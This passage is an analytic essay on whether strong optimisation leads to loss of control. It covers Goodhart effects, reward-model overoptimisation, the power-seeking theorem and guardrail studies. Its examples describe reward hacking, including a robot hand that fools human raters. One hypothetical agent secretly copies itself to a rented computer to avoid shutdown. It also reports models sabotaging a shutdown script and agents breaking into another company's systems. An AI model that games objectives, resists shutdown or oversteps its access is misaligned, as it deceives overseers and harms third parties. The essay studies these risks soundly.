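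Some theorists expect machines to become more like consistent maximisers on their own, because an agent that wastes opportunities through inconsistent preferences has a reason to correct those preferences. Grace doubts that such corrections always help. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

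Commercial incentives could also favour the middle. If strong optimisers cause damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something weaker, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the customer. In 2022, she could imagine demand staying mostly with systems that turn an input into an output, such as chatbots and image generators. AI companies have since put great effort into agents that work on their own for hours, so the incentive to build more capable agents has proved strong.

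That does not make these agents maximisers. An agent can work for a day on a software project because it has learned how such projects are usually done, without any drive to finish it regardless of the consequences. Grace's objection to the loss-of-control argument is that nobody has established how goal-directed machines would have to be to cause a disaster, or how quickly training and the market are pushing them towards that level.

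## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect objective

A program can do damage with a bad objective even if it has no goals of its own. It only has to compare many plans and return the highest-scoring one, as best-of-n selection does. Even when the objective is right, the chosen plan can turn out worse than estimated, because every estimate contains some error and the search favours plans that were overestimated.

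### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three routes all take exactly 100 minutes, and a router estimates each time separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the three averages 95.8 minutes. A dispatcher who picks that route therefore expects to save about four minutes on average, but the trip still takes 100.

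Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the disappointment depends only on the number of options and the spread of the errors. The figures for up to ten options come from their paper, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows how to calculate them for more options.

| Routes compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Promised time, when every route takes 100 minutes |
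|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100.0 minutes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 95.8 minutes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 92.3 minutes |
| 100 | 2.51 | 87.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 83.8 minutes |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 67.8 minutes |

The overestimate keeps growing as the number of options increases, but it grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations for n options. A person who compares three routes is wrong by four minutes, while a machine that compares ten billion with the same estimates is wrong by 32 minutes.

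The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes only that each estimate is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, because the search picks the highest estimate. Its true value is at most that of the best option. The chosen option's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

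The average disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. When three options differ, the best one wins more often, and its estimate is unbiased. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the search picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. At two standard deviations it is 0.21. The original paper greatly understated the curse in these cases, giving 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Errors that all the options share also do less damage. If a router leaves out the time for loading the van, every route looks ten minutes too short, but their ranking doesn't change.

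None of this means that searching is a mistake. Suppose the true times of the routes vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the errors still have one of 5. Then 80 per cent of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences, a share that Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls the reliability of the scores. The overestimate for the best of n is

√( V × (1 − reliability) ) × m

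where V is the variance of the errors and m is the figure from the middle column of the table. The best of 100 routes looks 28.0 minutes faster than average and is really 22.4 minutes faster. For the best of 10,000 the figures are 43.1 and 34.5. The disappointment has grown from 5.6 minutes to 8.6, but the customers get their parcels sooner. On its own, the curse makes people overconfident without making them worse off.

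That changes if some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose half the routes pass through a new housing estate that the map covers badly. Their estimated times scatter more widely, so they fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and the router usually picks one of them. The longer it searches, the more likely it is to pick a route from the estate, where its estimates are least reliable. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, and Ben-Haim asks where those expectations are supposed to come from.

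### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one of four effects known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separated them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks favourable errors | The route with the shortest estimated time takes longer than the estimate |
| Extremal | The score tracks the aim in the usual range but not beyond it | Faster rounds please customers, until the driver saves time by throwing parcels over fences |
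| Causal | The score and the aim have a common cause, so raising the score leaves the aim unchanged | Careful drivers have clean vans and few complaints, so the firm washes every van and gets as many complaints as before |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the score | Drivers paid per completed delivery mark parcels as delivered before leaving the depot |

The regressional form can't explain why more optimisation would ever make things worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case in which true values and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve. If the errors average zero,

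expected true value = average + (score − average) × Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(error) )

The fraction is 0.8 in the routing example, and it is never negative in any case. A higher score therefore always means a higher expected true value, though the expected true value rises by less than the score does. It can fall as the score rises only if something else is wrong with the objective.

### Objectives that leave something out

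An objective may omit something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that people want more of several things, that the objective includes only some of them, and that all of them compete for limited resources. They show that, under certain further conditions, optimising the objective far enough reduces true value without limit, whatever the optimisation method.

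A small example shows where the harm comes from. The delivery firm has ten hours of staff time a day to divide between speed and careful handling. It now spends two hours on each and wastes the other six. The objective counts only speed. The table gives the true value under two assumptions, that it is the sum of the logarithms of speed and careful handling, or that it is the sum of their square roots.

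| Hours on speed | Hours on care | True value (logarithms) | True value (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 0 | no lower limit | 3.16 |

At first the optimiser increases speed by using idle hours, which takes no time away from careful handling. Once those hours are gone, it can increase speed only by reducing care. With logarithms, no amount of speed makes up for a complete lack of care, and the value falls without limit. With square roots, the value also falls from its peak, but even when the firm takes no care, it remains higher than when the firm was idle.

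An incomplete objective does not always lead to disaster. Much depends on how bad it would be to lose what the objective leaves out altogether, and on how much slack there was to use up first. Both depend on the world and on what people value, so we can't infer them from the optimiser's strength. Early results are also a poor guide, because the first two rows look like a complete success under either assumption.

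### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of behaviour raises its average score while lowering the average true value. Such a proxy would be safe however hard a machine optimised it. They show that, across all possible policies (rules for choosing actions, including partly random ones), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two rates every policy the same.

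This is a demanding condition, as three routes are enough to show.

| Policy | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 0 | 0 |
| Always route B | 10 | 10 |
| Always route C | 20 | 100 |
| A on 80% of days, C on 20% | 4 | 20 |

The proxy ranks the three routes correctly. But a router that switches from always taking B to the mixture in the last row doubles its proxy score and loses more than half the true value. The proxy overstates C's value, and mixing policies exploits this. The problem would disappear if the router had to take the same route every day. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite.

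The theorem shows that a bad trade exists somewhere, but not how bad it is or whether an optimiser would make it. In the table, a router that fully maximises the proxy always takes C, which is the best route. A proxy can therefore be hackable in this sense and still lead to the right choice when fully maximised.

### Light and heavy tails

Another line of theory concerns how large the errors in a score can get. An error distribution has a light tail if the chance of an error bigger than z falls at least exponentially as z grows, and a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly. Adult heights have a light tail, since no adult is ten times as tall as another. Typing errors can have a heavy tail, because one extra zero multiplies a figure by ten and three extra zeros multiply it by a thousand.

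Suppose the router's estimates are exact, except that one route in a thousand contains a street with a mistyped speed limit. The typo makes that route look better than every correctly mapped one, although it is only average. In one version, all the typos are the same size, so the errors have an upper limit and their distribution has a light tail. In the other, the sizes vary so much that the largest typo outweighs everything else. The table shows how good the chosen route actually is, in standard deviations above the average route.

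| Routes searched | No typos | Typos of equal size | Typos of wildly different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

If the typos are all the same size, a very long search finds so many mistyped routes that it can pick the best among them, and route quality recovers. If their sizes vary wildly, the search returns the route with the biggest typo, which is no better than one picked at random even though its score is higher than ever.

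Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for models whose training penalises KL divergence from the base model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, loosening the penalty can raise the true value as far as one likes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base model.

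Such policies can also look almost unchanged. A router might behave normally on 99 per cent of mornings and on the rest take one particular route that had a probability of one in a billion under the base distribution. Its KL divergence from that distribution is about 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from picking the better of two random routes. If a typo makes that route look a thousand standard deviations better than average, the router's average score rises by ten standard deviations. If the errors had a light tail, ones that large would be so rare that reaching them would require a far larger divergence.

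Independence is a strong assumption, since a route may be bad for the same reason that the map is wrong about it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law*. They found that if both the true value and the error have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. They also constructed an example in which the true value is light-tailed, the error is heavy-tailed, and overoptimisation occurs.

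Kwa and colleagues also examined the reward models that developers use to score language models' answers, and found tails consistent with the light, safer kind. This is encouraging, but the theorems describe what happens as optimisation grows without limit, and every real search stops. In the column for equal typos, a firm that went from a hundred routes to a thousand lost 40 per cent of its gain, and would have had to search far beyond ten thousand to get it back.

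### Overoptimisation of reward models

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers as a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues set out to measure how far one can optimise against such a proxy before the results get worse. Asking people to judge millions of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of people, and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from up to 90,000 of those labels.

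They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score follows

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n selection
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

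where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much true reward the first steps of optimisation bring, and b how quickly the proxy goes wrong after that.

The peak for best-of-n follows from setting the slope to zero. The slope of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n selection gives these results:

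| Answers drawn | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 nats | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 nats | 0.00 |

The first hundred draws bring most of the benefit. The gold score declines slowly because drawing more answers adds so little KL divergence. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each training step builds on the changes made by earlier steps. It also needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so divergence alone is not enough to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

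The best-of-n formula was chosen using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the outcome of searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

One result goes against the simplest version of the loss-of-control argument. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model had less to gain from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. In this experiment, overoptimisation depended on the quality of the scorer and the amount of optimisation, not on the ability of the model being optimised. I wouldn't put much weight on this result today. The researchers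 compared only two sizes, thought the models too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warned that their curves might break down once models could.

The "true" reward in this experiment was itself a model, so the experiment measures how the proxy drifts from this gold model, but not how the gold model differs from what people want. Both models also came from the same family and may have shared the same errors, which would make the proxy look better than it was. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, but the study again used a model, GPT-4, in place of human judges. Correcting for a known flaw, the tendency to reward long answers, did not stop the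 overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could find the peak only by going past it, and they found no clean rule for how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

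σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The term with K reflects the fact that a policy close to the original can't be much better than it. The term with M reflects limited information. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the rest must be treated as average because nothing is known about them. At most, a method can find the best of those 2M answers, or of the relevant ones, which is why √(2 ln n), the limit from the optimiser's curse, appears here again. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the data can't guide further optimisation.

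Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit on the gain only slightly. With p = 1, 600 comparisons can support about 7.1 nats and a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), those figures rise only to 13.3 nats and 5.2 standard deviations. A developer would need about a trillion comparisons to double the maximum gain available with 600.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, while M itself, the number of comparisons, explained 57.1 per cent. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels.

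The evidence is strong for the logarithm but weaker for the square root. Plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent in the same test, and did slightly better than the square root when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. The mathematics also sets a ceiling on the gain and doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak. The actual rewards did not quite follow a bell curve. In all four questions the researchers examined closely, very bad answers were more common than very good ones.

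Under this rule, how much optimisation is safe depends on how much the developer knows about what people want. A developer can easily increase K because computing power gets cheaper, but increasing ln M by the same amount takes exponentially more human judgements, or a better source of them.

### Three gamed objectives

The experiments with reward models report averages, which don't convey how strange individual failures can be. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many from the researchers involved. Three of these accounts show different ways an objective can fail.

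In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers trained an agent to maximise the game's score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. Players get points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there until the game ended, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The same objective might have worked well if the targets had been arranged slightly differently, so nobody could have judged the objective without also studying the course.

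Another team tried to avoid such problems by basing the reward on human judgement. A robot hand had to grasp objects, and people watched pairs of short clips, filmed from a single camera, and chose the one in which it did better. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold something it wasn't touching. Training reinforced whatever looked like a good grasp to the viewers, so the robot learned to mislead them without any plan to do so. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

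The third case is from NetHack, a difficult dungeon game in which the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Klissarov and co-workers gave the agent extra rewards based on a language model's judgements of progress in the game, and it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than with any earlier method. When they watched it play, they found that it stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, and ate it. This made the game's hero hallucinate, so that nearby monsters changed their appearance at every step. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching her.

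Earlier algorithms ran with the same faulty check and never exploited it. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly and found rarer effects. If they are right, the flaw was harmless while the searches were weak, and good results from weaker systems were no evidence that the objective was sound. The router's typos are similar, since a search through ten routes rarely finds one.

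Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how often objectives fail like this. In each of these three cases, the score looked fine, and someone noticed the problem by looking at the behaviour.

### What decides whether more optimisation helps

Sometimes the score and the aim are the same. A Go program that maximises its chance of winning is doing exactly what its developers want, and a program that searches for proofs gets credit only for those that a correct checker accepts. In these cases, more search can waste electricity, and the program's estimates along the way can be wrong, but raising the score does not sacrifice the aim.

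Elsewhere, the outcome depends on whether the objective improves as fast as the search. In the best-of-n formula, halving a reward model's b doubles the distance d at which true reward peaks, which quadruples the KL divergence, and also doubles the true reward at the peak. A developer who improves the scorer this much can use a much stronger search and get a better result. A developer who only adds computing power stays on the old curve and eventually passes its peak, after which true reward falls. The position of the peak also depends on where the scorer's errors lie. A scorer that is slightly wrong everywhere can remain useful under a great deal of search, but one that is right almost everywhere and absurdly wrong in a few places may fail as soon as a search is good enough to find those places.

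The proxy score rises on both sides of the peak, so somebody has to measure the aim separately to find out which side they are on. The owner of the delivery firm can ask a few customers each week whether their parcels came at a good time and in one piece. If their answers get better as the rounds get shorter, she can let the router search for longer. If they get worse, she has lost only a few weeks. This check wouldn't work for her second depot, because the answers would come too late.

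## Whether a human-specified objective limits what the machine does

People choose a machine's objective, even when it is flawed, and this suggests a reply to the loss-of-control argument. If the delivery firm's router searched a million times harder, it would put the stops in a better order, but it wouldn't try to acquire other businesses or remove the dispatcher. People compete for power and fear death because evolution gave them those drives, and nobody has programmed anything similar into a router. On this view, whoever writes the objective still decides what job the machine does, and better search only makes it do that job better.

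The reply has three versions, each relying on a different fact about the machine. The first is that the objective determines the machine's goals. The second is that guardrails remove harmful plans before the machine can choose them. The third is that the task is so narrow and short that the machine would gain nothing by acting more widely.

### Ends and means

The first version resembles the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions because it finds the means to what we want but can't tell us what to want. Immanuel Kant thought that reason can also judge which goals are worth having. The philosopher Sasha Mudd applied their dispute to AI in an Aeon essay of October 2026. According to a summary by Downes (2026), in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, she argues that people who equate intelligence with optimisation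 are taking Hume's side. She worries that people may get so used to machines predicting and serving them that they stop asking "what ends deserve our allegiance in the first place". Downes disagrees with her conclusion and points out that Hume also believed in a moral sense.

Hume's view gives some support to both sides of the argument about control. If reason only finds means, a machine will never reason its way to ultimate goals it didn't start with. But it will also never reason its way out of a bad goal, which is what MIRI fears. If Kant's view applied to machines, a sufficiently intelligent one might reject the objective people had written, so the objective would not reliably limit it either.

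An objective also limits a machine less than it seems to, because it ranks outcomes without listing the permitted means. Suppose the firm replaces its router with an agent that can send emails, hire vans and rent computers, and gives it the objective of delivering as many parcels as possible by Friday evening.

1. The agent can deliver 100 parcels a day, or 500 in the week. There is a 20 per cent chance that the owner will switch it off on Tuesday evening to save money, which would leave the total at 200. If the agent simply gets on with its work, it delivers 440 parcels on average.
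2. It could instead spend part of Monday copying itself to a rented computer that the owner doesn't know about. This costs 10 parcels' worth of time and guarantees a total of 490.
3. The objective counts only parcels, so it ranks the second plan higher. A search that considers both plans and maximises the objective will return the second.
4. Hiring every spare van in town might raise the total further. The objective gives no weight to the other firms that need vans.

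Staying switched on and keeping resources are instrumental goals here. The agent has a reason to copy itself even without a fear of being switched off, because copying helps it achieve its objective whenever the chance of shutdown is above 3.3 per cent. The owner can forbid copying only if she anticipates it.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how common such incentives are, using a standard model of planning called a Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An objective gives each state a reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards matter, since a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

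They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible objectives:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown and remain off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently into one of three jobs: planning rounds, checking invoices or answering customers. Each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward, while being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

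We can also calculate how often staying on is better. On the same scale, shutdown is worth its own reward, and staying on is worth (1 − γ) times the reward for being on plus γ times the reward for the best job. The shutdown reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that staying on beats it equals the average value of staying on, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4.

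| Discount rate γ | Objectives that favour staying on, with 3 jobs | With 99 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the next state counts) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% | 99% |

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers to shutdown and the three jobs. For an agent with a very long horizon, shutdown is best in 6 of them and staying on is best in 18. The proof relies on this kind of symmetry. The options that follow one choice must include a copy of the options that follow the other, so that swapping the labels of some states turns an objective that favours the second choice into one that favours the first. Then the relabelled objectives favour the choice with more options at least as often as they favour the other. Turner and colleagues show that these symmetries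 occur in many environments where an agent can be shut down.

### From optimal policies to trained models

The theorem counts objectives, but developers don't choose objectives at random. If someone sets the reward at 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the best policy is to switch off at once. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes such results as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent". The developer still has to choose an objective from the minority or make sure that the agent can't act on the incentive.

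Power in the theorem can also be very modest, and in the example it amounts to a choice between three office jobs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines will lack such competing concerns or give them very little weight.

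This is a serious gap in the argument, but Thorstad's evidence that machines will have the competing concerns is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but its answer doesn't show what an agent would do with tools and a deadline, or whether it would notice a less obvious harm.

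Another objection is that real systems are not optimal. Turner and co-workers left the extension to trained systems for later, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), takes it up. *The Veto Variable* summarises two other extensions. Turner and Tadepalli covered a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another, whether or not they are optimal. Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result assumes that training produces a goal, which is still disputed. Turner has argued that trained models don't generally pursue their reward, so a theorem about reward functions can't be used directly to predict what they will do.

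Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further, arguing that the general idea is perhaps too vague to have predicted anything, and that similar predictions made before there was any evidence have a very low success rate. The criticism about vagueness applies more to the general idea than to the theorem, which has exact terms. But those terms describe a small, fully known world in which the agent makes no mistakes. Nobody could have used the theorem to predict, for instance, that models which sabotaged a shutdown script would mostly stop once their instructions put shutdown first.

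### Guardrails inside the planner

The second version of the reply puts the limit in the planner. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs AMI Labs. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) called for systems that plan actions to fulfil an objective and are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". These systems rely on a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that someone specifies a target state, and an optimisation procedure then looks for actions that the world model predicts will lead to it. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems safe by construction, and that he compares the risk to that of air travel.

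A guardrail's effect depends partly on whether it is a penalty or a ban. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that a system with safety penalties in its reward may accept a violation in exchange for a gain elsewhere. Suppose the delivery firm has three routes and a rule against passing the school at half past eight. The northern route takes 100 minutes and avoids the school. The main road takes 92 minutes and passes the front gate, and a back lane takes 88 minutes and passes the rear gate. The table compares the router's choices when the map shows both gates and when it omits the rear one.

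| Rule | Correct map | Rear gate missing from the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | Back lane | Back lane |
| 10-minute penalty for passing the school | Back lane (98 minutes with the penalty) | Back lane |
| Ban on passing the school | Northern route | Back lane |

With the correct map, the ban works however hard the router searches and however much time the banned routes would save. With the faulty map, the ban removes the main road but leaves the back lane, which the router picks because it is the fastest route left. In general, the machine chooses the highest-scoring plan the rule allows, so the rule guarantees safety only if it excludes every harmful plan. If the rule misses even one, the machine will choose that plan if it scores highest.

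As with the mistyped speed limits, a stronger search is more likely to find a harmful plan that the rule allows. If one plan in ten is harmful and the rule catches 99.9 per cent of those, one plan in 10,000 is both harmful and allowed. A search through ten random plans will rarely include one, while a search through 100,000 almost certainly will. The comparison with aircraft fails here because engineers can test a wing against the loads it will meet, and nothing in the wing searches for a load they missed.

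Guardrails may also be hard to apply to long plans. LeCun says that predicting further ahead requires more abstract models, which leave out details that nobody could forecast. A planner could not apply a rule about school gates to the later parts of a plan if its model left out the gates. LeCun also describes curiosity as trying actions whose results are uncertain and learning from what happens, as babies do when they throw toys off a highchair. A guardrail that relied on prediction would have to block some of those actions, or let the machine find out which ones were harmful by trying them.

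### Tests of predictive guardrails

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prediction-based guardrails on four language model agents. In one setting, the agent could ask a model, usually the one it ran on, to predict the result of a proposed action, and could ignore the prediction. In another, a gate checked each eligible action and sent back any it rated too risky. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for office-type computer tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, resources and information.

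| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional advice | Safety, gate | Task completion, no prediction → gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

The gate improved every agent's safety score here, although none came close to 100 and the gate used about six times as much text processing. In simulated household tasks, the share of Gemini's runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20 to 33 per cent with the gate, but the share fell for the other three agents. Several models caught far fewer risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next step. This was not visible in their overall accuracy, because most actions were harmless and a model could score well by predicting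 no trouble.

Zhao and colleagues then inverted the predictions that Qwen received. The safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has fewer chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that a guardrail detects danger. They also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, which gave the gate reliable information about that action's immediate effect. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions. Reliable information about one step didn't prevent violations later in the task.

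These guardrails relied on language models, which LeCun considers the wrong basis for a world model, so the results don't refute his design. A more accurate predictor might do better, but accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. *SafePred* (2026), which introduced one such guardrail, found that it was limited by the quality of its reasoning and of the safety policy people wrote for it. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that mistakes in observation, memory or execution can lead to unsafe decisions.

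By LeCun's own account, his design offers no reassurance about today's agents either. He said in April 2026 that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). But in Seoul on 12 October he called the idea of an AI takeover science fiction (Park, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). He argued that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also relied on fine-tuning, the method he had hoped to replace, saying that developers can use it to train language models not to give dangerous answers.

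### Closed action spaces and open tools

A chess engine can stay harmless without a world model because the software around it accepts only legal moves. Bribing the opponent or stopping people from unplugging it would help it win, but no chess move can do either. The worst the engine can do is lose, and people can know this without being able to predict any of its moves.

*AI and World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks in general. If an outer system can veto whatever a network produces, engineers can build and test a theory of how the whole device behaves without understanding the network. In the extreme case, a network is safe if someone throws away everything it produces.

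Suppose a language model agent has to win the same game on a computer where it can also run commands. Besides playing good moves, it can edit the file that stores the position or replace the opposing program with a weaker one. The objective is the same, but there are far more possible plans. Nobody can list in advance everything the agent could do with a command line, because it can use it to write new programs.

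In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, which shows how much this difference matters. LeCun, interviewed by Forlini (2026) for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He said such incidents were totally preventable. If he is right, the incident is strong evidence against the first version of the reply, because the agents pursued what people had asked for and still broke into another company's systems, which only a secure sandbox could have prevented.

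### Narrow tasks with short deadlines

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the third version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. A translation service could be far better than any human translator without making long-term plans. A company could combine such services to do almost anything a general agent could do, while people decided what to combine them for. The short-term AI that Barak and Edelman recommend is similar.

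The table of discount rates supports part of this argument. When only the next state counts, the extra options from staying on have no value, and the tendency to stay on disappears. For example, staying on until tomorrow does not help a router that must return a route within one second.

How short a task has to be depends on how quickly wider action pays off. Suppose a job needs 60 minutes of computing, and the agent could take over a second computer in 5 minutes and then work twice as fast. It would finish in 35 minutes, so even a one-hour task favours acquiring resources. If taking over the computer needs a minutes of full attention and multiplies the working speed by s, it saves time on any job longer than

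a × s / (s − 1)

In this example, the threshold is 10 minutes. If the agent could take over the computer in three seconds, the threshold would be six seconds. A deadline that removes the incentive for a slow machine may therefore not remove it for a faster one.

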